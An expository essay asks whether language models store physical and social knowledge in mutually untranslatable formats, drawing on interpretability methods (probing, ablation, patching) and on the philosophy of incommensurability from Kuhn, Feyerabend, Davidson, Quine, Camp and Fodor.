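# Whether language models represent different domains in mutually inaccessible formats

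## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and in doing so they learn a great deal about the world. Some of this knowledge is about the physical domain, which includes objects, materials, places, quantities and physical events. For example, a model may learn that copper conducts electricity or that a dropped glass breaks. Other knowledge is about the human domain, which includes people's emotions, beliefs, goals, social relations, norms and values. A model that can explain why a man is angry when a colleague takes credit for his work has some knowledge of the human domain.

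Engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Nobody decides in advance how a model will store its knowledge of physical things or its knowledge of people, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether the two share a code. One possibility is that they are stored in separate codes that nothing can translate into each other and that the model cannot use together.

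The claim concerns format, meaning how information is encoded, as distinct from what the information is about and where in the model it is processed. Two domains can be processed in different places and still share a format, just as a library can keep law and medicine books on different floors with both written in English. The formats would be mutually inaccessible if the books were written in two different scripts and no reader knew both, even if they were shelved side by side.

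If the strong claim were true, language models should have trouble with ordinary text that draws on several domains at once. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detective novel. Predicting a word near the end can take deduction to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to attribute motives, and physical reasoning to work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. A model that stored social and physical information in mutually inaccessible formats might work out the motive and the bullet's path separately but still be unable to combine them to identify the murderer.

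### How a transformer holds information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that update it. This changing vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the token's identity. By the last layer, the model can compute its next-token prediction directly from the residual stream.

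To write, in this setting, is to add. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues express the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

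Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, and each other term is what one layer added. A later layer can use any earlier layer's contribution unless something in between has cancelled it.

The neurons are the units inside the MLP. Each one takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Many neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that humans see as unrelated. Researchers have therefore moved much of their attention from neurons to directions, which are lines in the space of possible vectors along which some concept or quantity varies.

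For example, if the stream held three numbers instead of thousands, "warm" might be at (0.9, 1.2, 1) and "scalding" at (3, 4, 1). We read a vector along the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. "Warm" gives 0.54 + 0.96 = 1.5 and "scalding" gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so position along d tracks heat. If "annoyed" is at (−1.2, 0.9, 1) and "furious" is at (−4, 3, 1), both give zero along d. Along a different direction, e = (−0.8, 0.6, 0), they give 1.5 and 5, and the two heat words give zero. The first two entries of each vector therefore carry both the degree of heat and the degree of anger, in two codes that do not interfere with each other.

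According to the superposition hypothesis, real models represent many more features than there are numbers in the residual stream, by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as unproven. They describe the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but has known counterexamples. Failing to find a common direction for two domains therefore does not show that they have no common format.

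### Probe, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations, the vectors it produces while it processes text. For example, a researcher might train a probe on the vectors for a thousand statements labelled true or false, to find the direction that best separates the two groups. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about which statements are true, in a form the probe can read. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise, so careful researchers also train it on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

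Information that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took an existing probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the residual stream into components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They ranked the components by how closely they lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top hundred of the two rankings shared twelve components. Removing components that ranked high on both measures changed the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, while removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed it on 6 percent. The gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 when the team ranked components on half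 the statements and tested on the other half, so the direction of the effect looks solid but its size depends on the set-up.

Ablation is the removal or overwriting of part of a model's activity to see what the model needed it for. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists zeros, average activity, noise, and activity from other inputs as possible replacements, and notes that zeros, the simplest option, typically put the network in a state it never met in training. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it. Removing d from "scalding" leaves (0, 0, 1), which no longer represents heat. Removing d from "furious" changes nothing, because "furious" has no part along d. If the model misjudges which liquid will burn a hand after d is removed, it needed that direction. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that it didn't use d, because a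 redundant copy or another pathway may have kept the behaviour going, as Barez and colleagues warn.

In patching, a researcher replaces the activity from one input, or the vector for one concept, with another and observes the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the researchers could read "soccer" in the residual stream. They replaced the soccer component with an equal amount of rugby at every token position, leaving the rest of each vector unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

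*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, explains that what a swap shows depends on its direction. The patched part was sufficient for the behaviour if activity from a successful run repairs a failing one, and necessary if activity from a failing run spoils a successful one. A part can be sufficient without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which several components each carry enough information to determine the answer. Patching any one of them flips the decision, but removing any one has no effect. In large models, researchers often estimate the effect of patching each neuron instead of patching every neuron in turn. Han and colleagues do this by multiplying the change in a neuron's activity between two inputs by the sensitivity of the output to that neuron.

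A good test of the claim about domains would be to patch the signal for degree from a sentence about scalding water into a sentence about an annoyed neighbour, and check whether the model now treats the neighbour as furious. In the toy model, this patch would fail because adding more of d does not add anger.

### Four readings of the claim

"The two domains are separate inside the model" can mean four different things, and it is easy to move from the weakest to the strongest without noticing. The weakest, separate neurons, is that different units process the two domains. Han and colleagues report something close to this, with largely distinct sets of neurons for physical and social tasks. The second, separate codes, is that the model encodes the same kind of information, such as degree, differently in each domain. The third, no translation, is that no mapping carries content from one domain's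 code into the other's. The strongest, no joint use, is that the model cannot use both bodies of knowledge on one problem.

Separate neurons can share a code. For example, one neuron might respond to scalding water and another to furious people, with both adding to a single direction for "intense". That direction alone would not be enough for a later layer to distinguish which neuron had written to it.

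Translation can still be possible between separate codes. In the toy model, a quarter turn of the first two numbers changes "scalding" (3, 4, 1) to "furious" (−4, 3, 1), and the same turn changes "warm" to "annoyed". *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger example using embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one vector. Two of these models, GTR and Granite, gave vectors for the same text with an average cosine similarity of −0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A program called vec2vec learned to translate from GTR to Granite without any matched pairs of vectors for the same text. On new texts similar to those used in training, the translation was closest to the correct vector, out of 8,192 candidates, 99 percent of the time. But a translation that works in one region of a code can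 fail in another. On patient records, which were far from the training texts, the success rate was 51 percent for the same two models and 1 percent for GTR and a third model.

A model could use information from two domains together even if it cannot translate between their formats. For example, a user might ask whether Ana, who is terrified of heights, will climb a ladder with a cracked rung. Some units could respond to "cracked" in the physical code and raise the score for "no", while others respond to "terrified" in the human code and raise the same score. The answer would then depend on both facts, even though neither was translated into the other's code. Such a model would struggle to judge whether Ana's fear is out of proportion to the danger, because that requires comparing the two. Joint use therefore comes in degrees, and adding up separate reasons is one of its easier forms.

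Each reading would take more ability away from a model than the one before it, but the later readings don't imply the earlier ones either. For example, a model with one code for everything might still fail to combine two facts because attention never brought them to the same token position.

To be testable, a claim of "no mapping" must also specify which maps count and how much error is tolerable. For any finite list of pairs, some function sends each item to its partner, even if it is only a lookup table. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choice. *Language Unalignability* (2026), a study of concepts that resist translation between human languages, shows one way to set these limits. It sets two conditions on a good map, with a tolerance for each, and counts a pair of concepts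 as unalignable if every map breaks at least one condition by more than its tolerance. This can happen when the source language makes a distinction within a concept that the target language lacks, so that any map merges what was distinct. The same would happen in the toy model if "annoyed" and "furious" shared one vector, because every map from heat to anger would then lose the difference between warm and scalding.

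vec2vec is an outside program that translates between codes. If a researcher can fit a map between two codes, that shows they line up, but patching is needed to test whether a model itself ever transfers content from one to the other.

### The problem of shared content

Between languages, at least, we know what a correct translation would be. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" state the same fact, and the standard methods rely heavily on such equivalences. *Cross-Lingual BERT Contextual Embedding Space Mapping with Isotropic and Isometric Conditions* (2021) describes the usual method, which takes word pairs from a dictionary, collects the vectors of one language in a table X and those of the other in a table Y, and finds the matrix W that brings WX as close as possible to Y. If W is restricted to rotations and reflections, an exact formula gives the best choice. *Are All Good Word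 Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) points out that the method also assumes the two sets of vectors have matching shapes, so that a linear map can turn one into the other.

The physical and human domains mostly concern different facts, so most of what a model knows about stones has no correct translation into its knowledge of people. A researcher can still fit a matrix between the two sets of vectors but, without a dictionary of correct pairs, has no way to tell whether it is right. The toy model matched "scalding" with "furious" without a proper basis. English speakers find the comparison natural, but the two words share only a high position on a scale. Training without a dictionary, as Jha and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. Their program trains without pairs, but to score it they still need the second model's vector for the same document.

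The requirement also appears in theory. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that its internal variables are a function of another agent's, whatever variables the other uses. They assume that both agents make identical predictions about some shared observations, that these observations split into at least two parts, and that each agent's variables account for all the dependence between the parts. The guarantee then holds exactly when each part alone is enough to determine the first agent's variables. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about another. The proof depends on the shared observations. Two codes that concern different things have none, so the theorem does not establish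 whether a translation between them exists.

A fair test therefore needs content that occurs in both domains, such as truth, degree, order in time and cause. A statement about copper and a statement about a promise can both be true, heat and anger both come in degrees, and a landslide and a divorce each come before or after other events. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) shows one way to test for cause, which is to ask a model whether one thing causes another, ask again with the two exchanged, and train a probe on the activations. The study reports that models can encode the direction of cause while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it. Testing joint use by behaviour alone can therefore mislead, because a wrong answer to a problem that mixes the domains need not mean that the information was missing or inaccessible.

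Tests of this kind cover only a small part of what a model knows. Finding a common signal for truth in the two domains would leave open whether anything else the model represents about copper has a counterpart in how it represents promises.

The alternative is to describe one event twice, in physical terms and in human terms. "An arm went up" and "Ana voted" can describe the same event, but neither sentence implies the other, since people also raise an arm to stretch or hail a taxi, and they can vote on paper. If a model cannot get from the first description to the second, the reason may be that the first leaves out the meeting and the motion being voted on, rather than that the two formats are mutually inaccessible. The experimenter would have to supply that context in physical terms too, which is hard to do without using words like "meeting". *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026)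 is probably the nearest attempt. It uses probes and steering (pushing activations along a chosen direction) to study how models connect abstract human values with concrete events. But the events that display a value are mostly things people do, so the comparison is more between abstract and concrete than between human and physical.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Evidence bears directly on the claim when it compares the physical and human domains within the same model. Han and colleagues did this with nine physical and nine social tasks, built from pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers. In one pair, sunlight is reflected by a calm lake in the first prompt and absorbed by ploughed earth in the second. In another, someone either takes credit for a person's work or helps them with a flat tyre, and the person's likely feeling changes from anger to gratitude. Training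 a truth probe on statements about metals and testing it on statements about motives would also provide direct evidence.

Much other work compares two languages, two tasks, two presentations of the same structure or, with vec2vec, two models, rather than two domains. This work can show what neural networks are capable of, but its evidence is indirect because it applies to the two domains only by analogy.

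Evidence that a model uses a common code across languages is also weak support for a common code across domains. Two languages share nearly all their content, so one code for both saves a model a lot of capacity. Domains such as stones and grief share little, so a common code would save little. Failures to share deserve more weight. If a model stores the same structure twice because it appeared in two presentations, the model has failed to share where sharing would have saved the most capacity.

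## Incommensurable theories and untranslatable languages

"Incommensurable" means having no common measure, and the idea goes back to Greek geometry. The standard example is the side and the diagonal of a square. Suppose some unit fits exactly q times into the side and p times into the diagonal, and take the largest such unit, so that p and q have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, p² = 2q². That makes p even, so we can write it as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², or q² = 2r², so q is even too. But then p and q share a factor of 2, which contradicts our choice of unit, so no such unit exists.

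We can still compare the two lengths. The diagonal is longer, and if the side is 12 centimetres, the diagonal is just short of 17, since 17² is 289 and twice 12² is 288. With finer units we can make the error as small as we like. Thomas Kuhn insisted for decades that incommensurable theories can also be compared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. The physicist Niels Bohr drew a different lesson in a conversation that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend later recalled. The discovery about the square led mathematicians to extend their concept of number, and they could then give the diagonal an exact length. Whether two things have a common measure depends partly on what we allow as a measure, just as whether two codes have a translation depends on which maps we allow.

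### What changes between theories

Kuhn and Feyerabend both applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories in 1962. Kuhn used it broadly in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to *Incommensurability and empirical comparability* (Carrier, 2002), he held that scientists on either side of a revolution have different concepts, work on different problems, judge solutions by different standards and even perceive things differently. For example, Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun, but not the earth, as a planet, while Copernican astronomers did the reverse. "Planets orbit the sun" makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary because the sun would have to orbit itself.

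Kuhn later narrowed the idea to language. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (Kuhn, 1983), he looked back after twenty years on the claim he had shared with Feyerabend that when the meanings of scientific terms change with the theory, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

Feyerabend (1962), in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, worked through an example from mechanics. Some medieval physicists held that a thrown stone keeps moving because an inner force, its impetus, pushes it along. Newton's momentum, mass times velocity, has the same value as the usual measure of impetus but a different role. Impetus causes the motion, while momentum results from it, and in Newton's physics steady motion in a straight line needs no cause. Defining impetus as the force that keeps the stone moving would preserve its role but give it the wrong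 value. By Newton's second law, force is mass times acceleration, so this force is always zero for a stone moving at constant velocity.

A map that researchers fit between two sets of activations can match their values perfectly, as momentum matches impetus, even if those values play different roles in the two systems.

Feyerabend allowed that one person may use concepts from two incommensurable frameworks on different occasions, but he forbade "the use of both kinds of concepts in the same argument" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Of everything in this literature, his rule comes closest to the claim that a model cannot use two bodies of knowledge together. He still thought that scientists could test incommensurable theories against each other. His example was Brownian motion, the random jiggling of small particles in a fluid. Einstein predicted its statistical pattern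 from the theory that heat is molecular motion, and the older thermodynamics could not explain it. The result favoured the molecular theory, although on Feyerabend's view no prediction of either theory could formally contradict a prediction of the other.

### Phlogiston

The best-known candidate for an untranslatable scientific term is probably "phlogiston". Many eighteenth-century chemists followed Georg Ernst Stahl in holding that things burn because they contain phlogiston, a principle of fire, and that burning releases it. In their theory, a metal heated in air also loses its phlogiston and leaves a powder, the calx. Heating the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, puts the phlogiston back and restores the metal. Antoine Lavoisier argued instead that the metal takes up oxygen from the air when it turns to calx, and that the charcoal removes this oxygen.

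Lavoisier concluded in 1785 that Stahl's phlogiston was imaginary, according to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, a reassessment of Kuhn's account. If a chemist of his school translates "phlogiston" as a word that refers to nothing, "charcoal is rich in phlogiston" and "calx is rich in phlogiston" become equally empty. The translation loses the difference between them, which Stahl's followers used to pick materials that would restore a metal.

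Translating "phlogiston" as "absence of oxygen" works better. "The metal gives phlogiston to the air" becomes "the metal takes oxygen from the air", which is true. "Dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for a gas in which candles burn brightly, becomes "oxygen". This translation works well for many laboratory reports.

Phlogiston theory's explanations don't survive translation into the terms of oxygen chemistry. Stahl's followers could say that metals resemble each other because they all contain phlogiston. In translation, metals resemble each other because none of them contains oxygen, which is a poor explanation because table salt contains no oxygen either and is nothing like a metal. Stahl's followers also struggled to explain why metals gain weight when they turn to calx, since they were supposed to be losing an ingredient. Guyton de Morveau went as far as suggesting that phlogiston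 had negative weight. In translation, the metal simply gets heavier because it combines with oxygen. This makes the phlogiston theorists' hardest problem trivial, so the translation has lost some of what they meant.

Adding "phlogiston" to the modern vocabulary instead of translating it wouldn't be enough, because other words changed along with it. Stahl's followers thought a metal was a compound of calx and phlogiston, while Lavoisier thought the metal was an element and the calx was a compound. Under Kuhn's no-overlap principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two kinds in one classification can share members only if one kind includes the other. Dogs can be mammals, for example, but they can't be cats. Iron likewise can't be both an element and a compound in one vocabulary, and a chemist who used both classifications at once would have conflicting expectations about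 what she could extract from it.

Kuhn's later paper *Dubbing and Redubbing* gives a less exotic example from chemistry. Chemists in 1750 took water to be an elementary body that was liquid by nature, so "H₂O", which also covers ice and steam, does not translate their word "water". They treated the difference between solids, liquids and gases as a difference between chemical kinds. "Liquid H₂O" picks out the right samples, but it relies on a distinction between a substance and its state that these chemists did not draw. "Gold" is easy to translate because it has nearly the same place in every vocabulary. On Kuhn's view, translation fails for particular groups of connected terms, but most of the language can be translated.

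The two sides may have been less sharply divided than this suggests. Some chemists accepted Lavoisier's evidence about weight but kept phlogiston as the matter of fire and light, and said that burning released it from the air instead of from the burning body. Some historians deny that the Chemical Revolution involved incommensurability. The example shows how a translation can fail, but it is weaker evidence that the two groups of chemists were confined to separate vocabularies.

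### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn used "translation" in a strict sense, so a theory he called untranslatable could still be understood. A translator in this sense follows a manual that gives, for each phrase and each context, a phrase in the other language that can replace it without changing whether the sentence is true. Human translators work more loosely, choosing between renderings that each lose something, and they may choose differently on the next page. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* makes the same distinction between interpreting an old theory in a later language and translating it into that language. Kuhn considered interpretation possible and essential, and translation neither possible nor essential.

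A historian who cannot translate an old theory can still learn its language. Kuhn did this as a graduate student with Aristotle's physics, which looked absurd to him until he realised that the word usually translated as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change. Learners pick up such terms from examples, several at a time, as physics students do with "force" and "mass". They become bilingual, even though there may be no manual for translating one language into the other.

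Kuhn held that bilinguals can add the old terms to their own vocabulary only if they keep the two sets apart and everyone in a conversation knows which set is in use. Otherwise "element" would mean two things at once.

Kuhn's account can be extended beyond spoken languages. In his notes to *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he says he is concerned with conceptual categories in general, including any we might attribute to animals. He adds that a vocabulary would have the same consequences however someone acquired it, even if a neurosurgeon had implanted it. By that standard, a trained neural network could also be bilingual.

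Kuhn also distinguishes between having different vocabularies and storing the same vocabulary differently. Two people may use a set of terms in exactly the same way but identify the things they refer to by entirely different features. He compares them to people whose maps of the United States have different coordinates. They give different numbers for Chicago but find the same city, provided that both maps preserve the relative distances. In this report's terms, the maps are separate codes that can be translated into each other. Incommensurability begins when the structures differ, so that no change of coordinates will line them up.

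Differences in storage can also be hard to see from outside. Kuhn imagines one group of students who learn "mass" through Newton's second law and discover the law of gravity by experiment, and another who learn it through the law of gravity and discover the second law by experiment. The groups agree about everything until the moon's orbit departs from their predictions. Then the first group is willing to revise the law of gravity but not the second law, and the other group the opposite. Ordinary conversation would never have revealed this difference, and ordinary prompts may likewise fail to reveal how a language model stores what it knows.

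### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

Donald Davidson thought the whole picture of rival conceptual schemes was confused. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he first considers total failure of translation, in which no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other.

1. People whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme. Anyone with a different scheme must therefore speak a language that does not translate into ours.
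2. To claim that such people exist, we need a reason to count their behaviour as speech, and that reason cannot depend on translating it.
3. Perhaps it is speech because it organises the world or experience. But we can only organise something that has parts. We can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but the instruction to arrange the closet itself and leave its contents alone makes no sense. If the speakers sort things that we can also pick out, their language must be very like ours.
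4. Perhaps it is speech because it fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. A different scheme would then be one that is largely true but not translatable.
5. We have no grasp of what it is for sentences in another language to be true apart from translating them. Davidson relies here on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski. A satisfactory theory of truth for German must yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German sentence.
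6. We therefore have no way to make sense of a language that we could not translate at all.

Davidson doubts that a chain of languages would get round this. Suppose Saturnian translates into English, and Plutonian translates into Saturnian but not into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If the speaker told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian.

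Davidson then turns to partial failure of translation. When a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged the boat's rig, or he may use "yawl" differently from us. We decide by working out which beliefs he could reasonably hold. Davidson's principle of charity says that to interpret anyone, we must assume that most of their beliefs are true, because otherwise we could not connect their sentences with anything. He infers that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours, and that no general principle settles whether a disagreement is over concepts or beliefs.

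This argument is much stronger against a total failure of translation than against a failure to translate, say, a group of twenty connected terms in chemistry. Davidson accepts that one language may have simple terms that nothing in another language matches, and that we can describe such gaps clearly when they are local and the rest translates well. Kuhn claimed little more than that in his later work.

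Davidson also remarks that Kuhn describes science before a revolution in the language that came after it, which suggests that the old ideas were translatable. Kuhn can answer with his distinction between translating a language and learning it. A historian who explains phlogiston in a modern book adds to the reader's vocabulary by teaching them how to use the old word. The explanation does not show that the old sentences had equivalents in the reader's original vocabulary.

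The bilingual also gives a reason to doubt the fifth step. A historian who has learned Stahl's chemistry knows that it is a language because she can speak it, and she can state when its sentences are true by using those same sentences. Davidson could reply that she now speaks one large language that contains both vocabularies, so everything in it translates trivially into itself. The dispute then depends on whether the two vocabularies count as one language. Kuhn's condition that a speaker must keep them apart suggests that they don't, at least where their classifications conflict.

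Another objection is that Davidson infers what could exist from what we could recognise. A creature might have an alien scheme even if no evidence could ever convince us that it did. Davidson would say that the word "scheme" means nothing in that case, but a reader who ties meaning less closely to evidence need not agree.

Unlike Davidson's interpreter, who has only speech and its circumstances to go on, researchers who study language models can remove a pattern of activity inside the model and see which answers change. Those changes give them a reason to treat the pattern as carrying information before they know what the information is. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't rule out a code inside a model that nobody has managed to read.

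### Too many translations, and options without a ranking

Willard Van Orman Quine reached nearly the opposite conclusion about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Quine argued that the linguist can make any of these work by adjusting the translation of other words, and that nothing in the speakers' behaviour settles which translation manual is right. Translation is therefore indeterminate because too many manuals fit. Kuhn thought that most of Quine's arguments could equally support the conclusion that often no manual fits at all. He read Quine as giving up the traditional notion of meaning because he assumed that anything expressible in one language can be expressed in any other. Similarly, if a researcher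 fits ten maps between two activation codes and all ten score equally well, the codes may have no single correct translation, but this doesn't support the claim that they can't be translated.

Philosophers who write about value use "incommensurable" in another sense. Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone might be torn between a career in law and a career in music. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Ruth Chang distinguishes the lack of a common unit from the lack of any comparison, and argues that such options can be "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. The person choosing understands both careers and can translate between them, but lacks a ranking.

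In the philosophy of science, Kuhn similarly held that scientists can agree that accuracy, simplicity and scope all matter but weigh them differently, and so rationally prefer different theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein had already written in 1949 of a "reciprocal weighing of incommensurable qualities" in the choice between theories. Weighing these qualities differently does not imply that anyone has failed to understand a theory.

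### Two domains in one model

Most of the theories in this literature are rivals, such as Stahl's and Lavoisier's accounts of fire. Knowledge of copper and knowledge of promises do not normally compete. In the nearest historical precedent, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler wrote in 1920 that if psychologists searched for connections between their own phenomena and those of other sciences and found none, they would have to recognise that their categories and those of natural science were incommensurable. Kuhn's later work also allowed that two branches of science existing at the same time could be incommensurable if they sorted the same objects into conflicting kinds.

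The physical and human domains sort some events differently. For example, raising an arm and voting overlap, but neither includes the other. By the no-overlap principle, the two cannot be kinds in a single classification. But we can describe one event in both ways without forming conflicting expectations about what will happen next. The domains would be incommensurable in Kuhn's full sense only if a model had groups of physical and human concepts that classified the same things in conflicting ways, so that no substitution between them preserved truth.

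Incommensurability concerns the content of theories, whereas the claim about language models concerns format. A model could store two incommensurable theories in the same format, just as Lavoisier and his opponents could both write in French. It could also store a single theory twice in different formats, like the two maps of Chicago. Finding incommensurable theories in a model would therefore not be evidence that it uses different formats, or vice versa.

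Two domains are incommensurable in Feyerabend's stricter sense only if the principles of one imply that the concepts of the other apply to nothing, as Newton's physics implies that there is no impetus. A model's training data might include work by philosophers who think that a finished physiology would show that there are no beliefs, but the model's information about how glass breaks doesn't imply that they are right. Total failure of translation, in Davidson's sense, is even less likely. A model writes about glass and grief in the same English, often in the same sentence, so its sentences about both translate into a language we know. This doesn't settle how the model encodes the two domains internally, because Davidson's test applies to sentences and not to activations.

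Quine's thesis would require many maps between the two codes that fit all the evidence equally well but disagree about particular concepts. Incommensurable values would require only that the model sometimes has no ranking of two options. A model asked whether to save a painting or keep a promise might not choose even if it stored both in one format, so its failure to choose would not be evidence of separate codes.

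The bilingual is the most useful comparison, because she can use two vocabularies on one problem without translating between them. Suppose she is a historian who wants to know whether one of Stahl's followers will be surprised when he weighs his calx. She reasons in his terms that the metal has lost phlogiston, so he will expect the calx to weigh less than the metal did. She then reasons in modern terms that the metal has gained oxygen, so the calx will weigh more. She concludes that he will be surprised, unless he believes that phlogiston has negative weight. She needed both theories to reach this answer, but she never needed a modern word for "phlogiston". Similarly, a model could use two codes on one problem even if it couldn't translate between them.

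Feyerabend might object that she only reports beliefs about phlogiston and never uses the concept to describe the world herself, so she hasn't broken his rule. That may be right, but the answer still depends on both bodies of knowledge. She can combine them because both lead to conclusions in words that the two vocabularies share, "lighter" and "heavier". She also has to track which vocabulary she is using at each step. A bilingual model would similarly need some part of its activity where results from both codes can be combined, and some signal that keeps one code from being read as the other.

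## Knowledge kept apart within one mind

The bilingual historian could use everything she knew about phlogiston and oxygen on one problem. People can't always use their knowledge so freely. A native speaker may hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, and a viewer who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see them as unequal. Philosophers have explained such cases in several ways, only some of which involve a difference in format. They have also argued about whether knowledge of people is different in kind from knowledge of things. Little of this work concerns language models, but most of it suggests something researchers could look for in one.

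### Maps and sentences

Philosophers usually model thought on language. In *Thinking with Maps*, Camp (2007) asked whether thought could also occur in maps, since psychologists often credit people, chimpanzees, rats and even bees with "cognitive maps".

Suppose a map shows a well, an oak 3 kilometres to its east, and a barn 4 kilometres north of the oak. Two sentences can carry the same information, but someone who has only the sentences must use Pythagoras's theorem to work out that the barn is 5 kilometres from the well, while someone with the map can measure the distance with a ruler. The difference grows with the number of places. Ten places have 45 distances between them, and ten marks on a map show them all. If a new survey moves the barn, the mapmaker moves one mark and nine distances change with it. Someone who had listed the 45 distances in sentences would have to correct nine of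 them, and the list would be inconsistent until the last correction. A list of grid references would need only one correction, but the reader would have to calculate every distance.

So converting a map to sentences can keep all the content but make it harder to use. Converting sentences to a map may change the content itself. "The barn is 5 kilometres from the well" doesn't specify the direction, but a mapmaker has to choose one. "Either the oak or the elm is hollow" and "Ana thinks that Ben has sold the barn" have no obvious equivalent on a map. Mapmakers can add conventions, such as a dotted outline for a barn that may not exist, but each one makes the map a little more like a language.

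Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, attributes the difference between maps and propositions (what sentences express) to structure. On her account, propositions are digital, universal, asymmetrical and recursive. Roughly, they have discrete parts, parts from any subject combine in the same way, those parts have different roles, and propositions can contain other propositions. Camp finds little evidence that maps have these features, although she accepts that many maps have a logic. Other philosophers think that maps and languages have the same kind of compositional structure.

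A map suits the layout of objects, while beliefs about other people's beliefs need recursion, which gives some reason to expect different formats for the two domains. A language model that worked this way would have separate codes, but it could translate between them except for contents that a map can't hold. To look for a map-like code, a researcher could change the vector for one town and ask the model how far that town is from several others. The model holds the distances in something like a map if all the answers shift to fit a single new position, and in something more like a list if only one changes. The researcher could then repeat the test with how close various people are to each other.

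### Information that a process cannot use

Two pieces of knowledge can share a format and still never be used together. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described a case of this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception and language comprehension depend on specialised systems called modules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine typical features of a module and treated one, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. A system is encapsulated to the extent that it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes an input.

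The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. A viewer who measures the lines learns that they are equal, but one still looks longer. She can translate between what she sees and what she knows, since she can say that the lines look unequal but aren't, but her visual system doesn't use the measurement. Information is blocked in only one direction, since the rest of her mind can use what she sees.

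Western adults tend to be more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, concluded that years of visual experience can change how people see the lines, though nothing they learn while looking will. They added that the evidence points to a critical period in childhood and doesn't show that adult vision can change in this way. Similarly, a process in a language model that doesn't use some kind of information in the prompt might have learned to use it with different training.

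Critics doubt that perception is as closed as Fodor thought. When a cough covers the missing sound in "the _eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but if the last word is "orange" they hear "peel". This suggests that the meaning of the sentence affects what they hear. Other apparent effects on perception may only be effects on judgement. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who threw a light one. The effect did not appear in a follow-up in which researchers told people to report only how far away the target looked.

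Fodor argued that general knowledge can't be encapsulated, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to what else she should believe. In principle, he wrote, our botany constrains our astronomy. How well a belief is supported also depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity. An encapsulated process, which can consult only its own database, could not take any of this into account. On Fodor's view, then, a person can draw on her beliefs about copper when reasoning about promises, and the reverse.

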